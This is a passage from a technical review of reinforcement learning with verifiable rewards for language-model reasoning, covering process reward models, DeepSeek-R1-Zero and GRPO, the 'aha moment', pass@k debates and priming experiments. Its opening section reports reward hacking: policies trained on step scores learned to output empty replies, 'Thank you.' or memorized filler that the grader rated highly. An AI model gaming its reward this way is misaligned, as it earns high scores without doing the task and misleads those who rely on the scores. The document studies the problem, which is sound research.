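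Cheng and colleagues then scored a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8. The sum is 1.0, and adding an empty but unobjectionable step that scores 0.9 raises it to 1.9. The minimum stays at −0.8 until the solver improves the bad step. With this change, step scores worked about as well as a reward for right answers, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems.

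| Starting model | Before training | Right answers rewarded | Step scores rewarded | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The "both" runs used known answers for only a tenth of the 8,000 training problems. The five-point lead in the last row depends almost entirely on one 40-question test, where the score was 82.5% instead of 60%, but the combination also scored higher with the other two models. Without any known answers, the policy still learned to exploit the reward in every experiment. In one, after 270 updates, it was producing empty replies or ones such as "Thank you.", which the process model scored highly.

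Other groups have had similar trouble. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one Qwen model collapsed within 50 updates when trained with the worst-step rule and a conventional process model. Training stayed stable longer with a process model trained without step labels. In *PAPO* (2026), where the process score came from a grading rubric, the policy eventually wrote memorized filler unrelated to the question. Multiplying the score by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one prevented the collapse, but the results were close to those from rewarding answers alone. Outside mathematics, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a run in which the process reward kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

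Recent designs therefore tend to base the reward mainly on the final answer. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, which is when an answer-only reward teaches nothing. On one difficult training set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced no correct samples for 79% of the problems, and a full pass of answer-only training reduced that only to 77.5%. The paper reports gains in average accuracy of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

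This rule does not make up for a poor process model. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applied it with several process models, and most of them left the policy worse than answer-only training did. One model trained on labelled steps left the policy worse than it was before training. Only the method the paper introduced gave a clear improvement. So DeepSeek was right about the danger of relying on step scores alone, but its experience does not rule out using them as a supplement.

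Where process rewards work, human judgement may contribute little. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that human step labels are reliable but expensive. Cheaper automatic methods usually infer the quality of a step from final outcomes, typically by sampling many continuations from the step and counting how many reach the right answer. The information in the resulting step scores therefore comes from checking answers.

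A program can also grade steps directly if it has a reference solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for the share of its steps whose calculations matched the human-written solution. The model solved 63.7% of the GSM8K test problems, against 53.8% with a reward for the answer alone. However, its reasoning looked worse on the 45 problems that they examined closely. The step-rewarded model's solutions differed in length from the reference by 6.5 steps on average, against 3.6 for the answer-rewarded model, and only 22% of them were logically well formed, against 40%. (The abstract describes the reasoning as more valid and closer to the reference length, which contradicts the paper's table.) When the final answer counted for a tenth of the reward, 60% of the solutions were well formed and accuracy was 61.1%.

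## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rewarding only the final answer

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which grade individual steps, and dropped them. Its best-known result came from R1-Zero, described in January 2025, which it trained from a base model with rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting. DeepSeek reported that the model began to reflect on its work and verify it, although nobody had shown it how. Most later claims that self-correction emerges from reinforcement learning rest on this run.

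### The training run

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning first. This approach is known as zero-RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers suspected that imitating human reasoning would limit what the model tried. They put each problem into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part between its own pair of tags. The template contains no instruction to check or correct the reasoning, or to divide the problem.

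The reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. For mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. For programming, it depended on test cases. The format reward went to answers that put the reasoning between the right tags. No person or learned reward model graded the reasoning. Once the model had mastered the format, every answer earned the same format reward, so total rewards differed only in accuracy.

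Each update used 16 sampled answers to each of 32 questions, so the full run of 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers, some 50 times as many as the *Tülu 3* run. DeepSeek set the penalty for drifting from the reference model very low ($\beta = 0.001$) and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, so the model could move far from its starting point. DeepSeek released neither the training code nor the data (Xie, Gao et al., *Logic-RL*, 2025), so outsiders cannot repeat the run exactly.

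### How GRPO assigns credit

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the current model writes a group of answers and a program scores them. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, which measures how widely they vary. Suppose four answers to a question earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones, including tokens in any correct steps. A clipping rule limits how much a single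 batch of samples can change the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26. One lucky solution to a hard problem can therefore have a large effect on the model.

Unlike PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, GRPO does not train a value function to predict the score from an unfinished answer. This saves a good deal of computing power. DeepSeek also argues that an unfinished answer is a poor guide to the final reward, because a model that revises its work may later contradict what it has written so far. PPO's usual penalty, which adds up token by token, may also discourage long answers, according to DeepSeek. GRPO thus leaves more room for long, self-revising text, but it does not identify which revisions helped.

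### How a reward for answers can encourage checking

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers to a question contain a check, and that 60% of those are right, compared with 50% of the rest. The average reward is

$$0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.5=0.52.$$

Answers with a check score 0.08 above this average, and the others score 0.02 below it. (The standard deviation here is about 0.5, so GRPO roughly doubles both figures.) Training will therefore make checks more common, even though the reward doesn't depend directly on them. The effect is visible only over many samples, because 40% of the answers with a check are wrong, and training makes those answers and their checks less likely. Of 512 sampled answers, about 102 would contain a check, and about 61 of those would be right.

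GRPO compares a group of answers to the same question, so it reinforces checks only if they are more common in the group's right answers than in its wrong ones, not merely because they are more common on easy questions.

This mechanism cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the samples, but it can reinforce a useless habit that accompanies right answers. Suppose that the 60% figure is due to careful set-ups, and that the model tends to follow a careful set-up with "let me verify this" and then verifies nothing. As training makes careful set-ups more common, the phrase becomes more common too. Each update also raises the probability of the phrase whenever it occurs in a right answer. This second effect would average out with unlimited samples, because equally careful answers without the phrase would earn the same credit, but a real run has a limited number. So although we would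 expect checking language to become more frequent if checks help, it might do so even if they don't.

### What DeepSeek observed

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several answers reached 86.7%. (The January version of the paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records.) On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. R1-Zero made these large gains without human examples of reasoning. Like o1's scores, they measure final answers, so the case for self-correction depends on what DeepSeek found in the model's text.

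Answers grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted how often the answers used ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", as well as "but" and "however". The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000.

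DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at update 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and the paper attributes a jump in accuracy and answer length at that point to the higher limit. The change may also explain some of the sudden increase in "wait".

DeepSeek called its most famous observation an "aha moment". In the January version of the paper, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still quotes, the aha moment is when the model learns to spend more time on a problem by re-evaluating its approach. In the revised version, it is the sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait". Both versions of the paper illustrate it with the same solution, written by an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. After some lines that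 the paper omits, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again.

The algebra before the interruption is correct, and the excerpt ends before any final answer. The excerpt clearly shows reflection, but the reader cannot tell whether the model had made a mistake or whether going back fixed one. DeepSeek does not report how often going back corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, considered it premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside DeepSeek's models.

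There is even less evidence on decomposition. DeepSeek lists reflection, verification and changes of strategy among the behaviours that emerged, but not dividing problems into parts, which it did not measure.

R1, the model the public used, is also not a good guide to what emerged in R1-Zero. DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, used the results as examples for generating more, and fine-tuned R1 on them. The developers preferred reasoning that included reflection and verification. They write that R1's vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect their own engineering choices.

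### How much depended on the base model

DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved. DeepSeek concluded that zero-RL depends heavily on the capacity of the base model and advised others to use large ones. *Ring-Zero* (2026) has since extended the method to a trillion parameters.

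At 32 billion parameters, training a model to imitate larger models' reasoning worked better than having it learn by trial and error. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, scored 47.0% on the AIME after DeepSeek trained it with zero-RL for more than 10,000 updates. The same base model scored 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning produced with DeepSeek's larger models.

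DeepSeek-V3-Base had also been trained on a lot of worked reasoning before the run began. DeepSeek writes that this reasoning came with the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which also included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. To test whether text from other reasoning models explained the result, DeepSeek applied zero-RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 came out. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9%. This is good evidence that the gains do not require exposure to o1-style text. The experiment doesn't show that self-correction was new to the model, because people were writing out corrections long before o1 and DeepSeek reports only final accuracy.

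Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, showed reflection before any reinforcement learning. An earlier pilot study, described in *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), had found reflection in other base models, but nobody had published a test of this one. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 questions from the MATH dataset in DeepSeek's template and collected eight answers per question. They counted an answer as reflection only if it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "recheck" or "think again", and a second language model also classified it as reflection. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false alarms.

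DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote a fair number of reflections. In one answer, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it proposed checking for an error and rechecking the problem's conditions. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions. The simplest reading is that training amplified an existing behaviour, as the arithmetic above would predict. Kou, Hou and colleagues found in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) that zero-RL rarely introduces the word "wait" to models that don't already use it.

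Liu and colleagues then tested whether R1-Zero's answers were more accurate when they included reflection. They took questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. This evidence against reflection is weakened by the model's high accuracy overall. R1-Zero solves about 96% of a standard set of MATH problems, so on many questions both groups were probably close to perfect. The model may also reflect more when an attempt is going badly, in which case reflection could rescue some attempts even if answers with reflection were no more accurate overall. Still, the comparison weakens the assumption that an answer with more reflection is more likely to be right.

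### Longer answers and a bias in the loss

Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's original loss function can lengthen a model's answers whether or not the extra text helps. Longer answers are therefore not always a sign that a model has learned to reconsider its work, though they are often taken as one. The loss function divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, so training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as much. For right answers, the same division favours short ones. As a result, a model that is often wrong can drift toward longer answers.

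Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and compared the result with the original GRPO on a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew longer with both versions while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing with the original GRPO but mostly stopped with the corrected version, which also produced much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy. Some of the growth in length was therefore a by-product of the loss. The same bias was in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, so it probably affected many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero.

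It is less clear whether the bias affected R1-Zero itself. The equation in *DeepSeek-R1* does not show the division by length, and without the code, outsiders cannot check what DeepSeek ran. The bias also doesn't easily explain why right answers got longer. On the MATH questions, the average right answer grew from 621 characters in DeepSeek-V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should favour shorter right answers. A habit of writing at length could have spread from hard questions to easy ones, but it seems likely that R1-Zero learned to write much of the extra text because it raised accuracy.

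Longer answers may also explain the fivefold to sevenfold increase in reflective words that DeepSeek reports. If DeepSeek counted these words per answer, and answers grew about as much in training as they did on these questions, then reflective words were no more frequent per line of text at the end of training than at the beginning.

### Logic-RL and SRPO

Xie and colleagues looked for an "aha moment" in a smaller experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. As with R1-Zero, the reward depended on the format and the final answer. The model's average accuracy on such puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and in the first 1,000 updates its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. Words such as "check" and "verify" gradually became more common. The model showed some reflection and verification by the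 tenth update, which is very early for training to have created it.

For their main run, Xie and colleagues used a different algorithm from GRPO and a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. A base model might have shown a sharper change, although its accuracy and reward curves were nearly the same when they tried one. In another comparison, one run became more accurate while its answers got slightly shorter, and a second produced longer and longer answers without becoming more accurate. The two runs differed in settings and puzzle difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it shows that accuracy and length don't always increase together.

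They also compared the rewards of answers with and without particular words. Answers containing "verify" scored higher, while answers containing "recheck" scored lower, perhaps because the model used that word when it was unsure. Answers with "re-evaluate" scored higher and answers with "reevaluate" lower. A hyphen cannot plausibly improve reasoning, and Xie and colleagues note that the unhyphenated spelling hardly ever appeared, so this difference shows the risk of reading too much into single words.

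In *SRPO*, the Kwaipilot team at Kuaishou (2025) reached a conclusion closer to DeepSeek's. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, first on mathematics and later on programming as well. The model scored 50.0% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's zero-RL run on the same base model, and needed about a tenth as many updates. The team found that the model rarely checked or reflected early in training but did so increasingly often later, and concluded that it had developed the ability to verify its own work.

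SRPO's loss weights all tokens in a batch equally, so the bias that Liu and colleagues described should not have made its answers longer. But the measure of reflection still depends on answer length, because the team counted an answer as reflective if it contained any phrase from a list that included "but" and "maybe", and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. If every 100 words had a 10% chance of including such a phrase, 27% of 300-word answers would count as reflective, and 65% of 1,000-word answers. The trend could therefore appear even if the model reflected no more often per word. The team also published examples in which the model went back and corrected itself, but did not report how often this changed the final answer.

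In the same project, training on mathematics alone produced long answers with careful checking, and the model carried step-by-step reasoning over to programming tasks. Training on programming alone also raised programming scores, but answers stayed short and the model often wrote code without analysing the problem first. The reward in both runs depended on the result, the answer format and whether the model mixed languages, but not on the quality of the reasoning. Whether such a reward leads to visible reasoning evidently also depends on the training problems.

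## What the model could already do before reinforcement learning

The results of reinforcement learning depend on the starting model as well as the training problems. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of the same size in the same way, and one became about twice as accurate as the other. They then altered the weaker model and trained it again to find out what it had lacked.

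### Two models learn Countdown

Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers, using the four arithmetic operations, to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Half of the puzzles in the experiment had three numbers and half had four.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B with PPO for 250 updates each, sampling four answers per puzzle. The reward was 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 for correct formatting. Both models started at a similarly low accuracy. After about 30 updates, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

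A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, counted four behaviours in the answers:

- Verification is checking a result, for example by comparing it with the target.
- Backtracking is dropping an approach after finding that it doesn't work.
- Subgoal setting is naming an intermediate result to aim for first.
- Backward chaining is working from the target back to the given numbers, for example by looking for a number that divides 75 when the target is 75.

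Verification and backtracking make up self-correction, while subgoal setting and backward chaining are closer to decomposition. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often even than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which still seldom backtracked. During training, verification and backtracking became much more common in Qwen's answers but stayed rare in Llama's. So training amplified behaviors Qwen already had, as it did with reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base.

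Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of checking phrases would suggest that the model was verifying less, although it was still discarding wrong attempts.

### Giving Llama the missing behaviours

Two model families differ in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the behaviours caused the gap. To test that, Gandhi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write worked Countdown puzzles that displayed chosen behaviours, fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them (a step they call priming), then ran the same reinforcement learning. One set of examples contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and one contained all four. Priming on these examples let Llama match or exceed Qwen.

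The primed model also wrote longer answers, so the extra text alone might have explained its improvement. As controls, the researchers primed Llama with placeholder text as long as the examples with all four behaviours, and separately with empty reasoning. In both cases, accuracy after reinforcement learning stayed at 30–35%, about where unprimed Llama had finished. Priming with empty reasoning harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

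Llama might also have learned from the examples how to solve Countdown puzzles. To test this, the researchers built a version of the examples that had all four behaviours but only wrong solutions, and Llama did just as well after training on it. However, a failed attempt at Countdown can still contain a good deal of correct arithmetic, and the examples may have taught some of that too.

Gandhi and colleagues' last intervention was less specific to one game because it changed the pretraining text. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, verification and backtracking were infrequent. They selected documents that contained the four behaviours and others that barely did, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. Each rewritten set had 8.3 million tokens. After further pretraining on the set rich in the behaviours,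 Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen had, but it improved only a little after pretraining on the other set. The two sets had the same format and amount of mathematics, so this is good evidence that the behaviours caused the difference.

When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the two forms of decomposition, explicit subgoal setting and backward chaining. Rewarding only right answers thus bore out the popular claim about self-correction but not the one about decomposition. Subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the examples paired either one with backtracking alone, so the reward does not always suppress them. Models seem to use them less when a better option is available. A puzzle with three or four numbers is small enough to solve by trial and error, and a wrong attempt is easy to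 spot because the target is in the question. Planning might be more useful on longer problems.

There are two other reasons for caution. Every priming set with useful behaviours contained backtracking, so none of the runs shows what subgoal setting does for a model by itself. And since Qwen carried on checking after it stopped saying so, Llama may likewise have stopped announcing its subgoals without ceasing to plan. (Researchers have since looked for decomposition in Countdown by examining the structure of the solutions themselves.)

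### Letting a model try many times

Another way to find out what a base model can already do is to give it many tries at each problem and measure pass@k, the share that it solves at least once in $k$ tries. Taking exactly $k$ samples gives a noisy result, so researchers usually take a larger number, $n$, and count the right ones, $c$. For one problem, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

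The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are right and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five answers, and 56 of them include neither right answer, so the estimate is $1-56/252$, or 78%.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and after training it solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 10% to 40%, but with many tries the base model would probably solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only one.

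| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate as the base model when each gives a single answer, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants only one answer. But it can no longer solve one problem that the base model could.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models trained with RLVR to the same models before that training, which for mathematics were base models. The trained models led at $k=1$, but the starting models caught up and usually passed them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points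 ahead of its trained version at 128 tries.

In one of their own runs, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Updates | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
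| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve about two-thirds of these problems when given 256 tries. Training nearly tripled its single-try accuracy on new problems, with most of that gain coming in the first 150 updates. Its accuracy with 256 tries fell, mostly after those updates.

### Does this mean training adds no new ability?

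Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, as developers currently practise it, does not create new reasoning. Their argument has four premises:

1. If a model solves a problem at least once in a few hundred tries, the problem is within its ability.
2. With that many tries, base models solve at least as many problems as the trained models do.
3. Almost every problem that a trained model solves is one that its base model also solves.
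4. The solutions that a trained model writes are ones that its base model was already likely to write.

If all four are true, training has only made existing solutions more frequent.

The evidence that base models catch up is extensive but less uniform than the abstract suggests. Yue and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model with five other algorithms. On the new olympiad problems, three of the six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 tries (69.2–69.7% against 69.1%) and three scored slightly lower. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, all six scored slightly higher. "About level" would describe these results better than "narrower", at least until training goes on longer.

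In two small samples, the starting models solved nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In a listed range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

There is much less evidence about the solutions themselves. Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to each token of a text on average. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But this test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. An average over tokens can also hide a rare and decisive step, such as a sudden change of approach. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million,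 it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

The premise about ability is the most disputed, because a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read solutions by hand. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks favour their argument but cover few problems.

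Yue and colleagues also printed two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One is for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four given items. The base model arrives at a negative number, writes that "there is an error in our calculations", and starts again. It runs into another contradiction, tries a different approach and gets the right answer, 73. So a base model can sometimes detect its own error and recover without reinforcement learning, although they picked the example by hand from 2,048 samples.

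However, the recovery is partly luck. In the printed solution, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other.

### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that such cases distort the comparison. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. The formula is the same, except that $c$ becomes the number of answers for which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. In the example with 10 answers, if only one of the two correct answers has sound reasoning, the estimate for five tries falls from 78% to 50%.

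They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which ByteDance and others trained from it with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as $k$ grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ends.

The effect was small on two easier sets of competition problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The grading is also a weak point. There were too many solutions for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning several times, and people checked some of its judgements on the hardest problems. The grader was told to accept only accurate and complete reasoning, so a base model that skipped steps could fail even when it had the right idea, which would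 exaggerate the trained model's lead. Still, the result casts doubt on treating one right answer in 1,000 as proof that a model can reason through the problem.

Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of how rewarding right answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, GRPO makes sound reasoning more common, just as it does with useful checks. This holds only on average. When they repeated the training themselves, a substantial share of right answers still contained flawed reasoning after 180 updates, even on questions the model almost always got right.

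### New problems hidden by lost ones

Another reply is that, even if pass@k is a sound measure, a falling total can hide gains. If a model gains 20 problems and loses 30, the total shows only a drop of 10. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

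They attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model gets one answer in eight right, its chance of at least one success in 256 tries is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. In their main run, accuracy with one try on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, on which the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it ever samples the right one.

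To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO gets no learning signal from such a group, but they gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so training could still make those answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The result is strong evidence against a general rule that RLVR cannot extend what a model solves, but weaker evidence of new reasoning, because a model that makes its usual mistakes less often will use other approaches it already had, and may use them often enough to succeed.

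Failing a problem 256 times also doesn't prove that the base model can't solve it. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has about a 28% chance of failing all 256. Some problems would therefore become "solvable" if researchers sampled the base model again.

### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, went further and deliberately tried to push models past their limits. Their method has three rounds. In each round, they first sample up to 256 answers per training problem to sort the problems by difficulty. Next, they take 20–43 problems at or just beyond the model's limit and fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions. Finally, they run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

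Across five models and three mathematics tests, the training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 test problems unsolved, and 226 of these became solvable after the training. In total, 350 problems were unsolved after the training, so about 38 that had been solvable before no longer were.

These are large gains, but it isn't clear how much of them came from reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues don't report a run that used only the teacher's solutions, or one that chose problems the same way but had no teacher. They prompt the teacher to reason in clear steps, pause about halfway to check its work, consider an alternative method and finish with a consistency check. So the models saw worked examples of stepwise decomposition and self-checking before each round of reinforcement learning.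 Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k at every $k$ they tested, so the result is compatible with their view.

Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and Wen and colleagues had relied on it to grade competition mathematics. Yet it started this experiment at 15.2% on MATH500 with one try, and at 0% on the 2024 AIME. Something in the test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably lowered its scores, and part of its improvement may have come from adapting to that setup.

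The average for ordinary RLVR also hides large differences. RLVR raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. Whether RLVR widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve evidently depends on the model.

### What counts as new

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new capability. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently, it will complete the whole solution about once in 1,000 tries. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts this as a new capability, since the full line of reasoning was absent from the base model's answers. Yue and colleagues would presumably call it better sampling.

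*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs a model favours, while leaving the model's internal representations of its own arithmetic errors, which are relevant to self-correction, largely unchanged. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the wider debate about what reinforcement learning adds to a model unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model on tasks where it already succeeds and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

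### Discovery and sharpening at a trillion parameters

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, but in *Ring-Zero*, Ant Group and its university partners applied zero-RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. The reward was again for correct answers and formatting. After the first stage of training, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family reached about 72%, even with more updates.

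The team also tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while accuracy with one try kept climbing. They call the first phase "discovery", in which the model starts to solve problems it previously couldn't solve in 1,024 tries, and the second "sharpening", in which it solves the same range of problems more reliably. If this holds up, both sides of the debate are right about different parts of a training run. It would also fit Chen and colleagues' observation that individual problems became solvable early in training.

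But "discovery" is too strong a word for what the team describes. They say the first phase unlocks abilities that lay dormant after pretraining, and call the base model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning cannot exceed. On this account, reinforcement learning amplifies a very rare behaviour, so that the model goes from almost never using a method to using it sometimes. Yue and colleagues could accept most of this account.

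*Ring-Zero* also reports that the model began to verify its work and to divide its reasoning under headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", without a reward for either. The team takes the headings as a sign that the model plans ahead. The evidence for both behaviours is a handful of sample answers. In the verification example, the model finds the volume of liquid in a horizontal tank, compares its result with a known formula, reviews an earlier integration and concludes that everything agrees. This is a real check, but there was no mistake to correct. Numbered steps are weak evidence of decomposition in any case, and here the prompt had asked the model to reason step by step.

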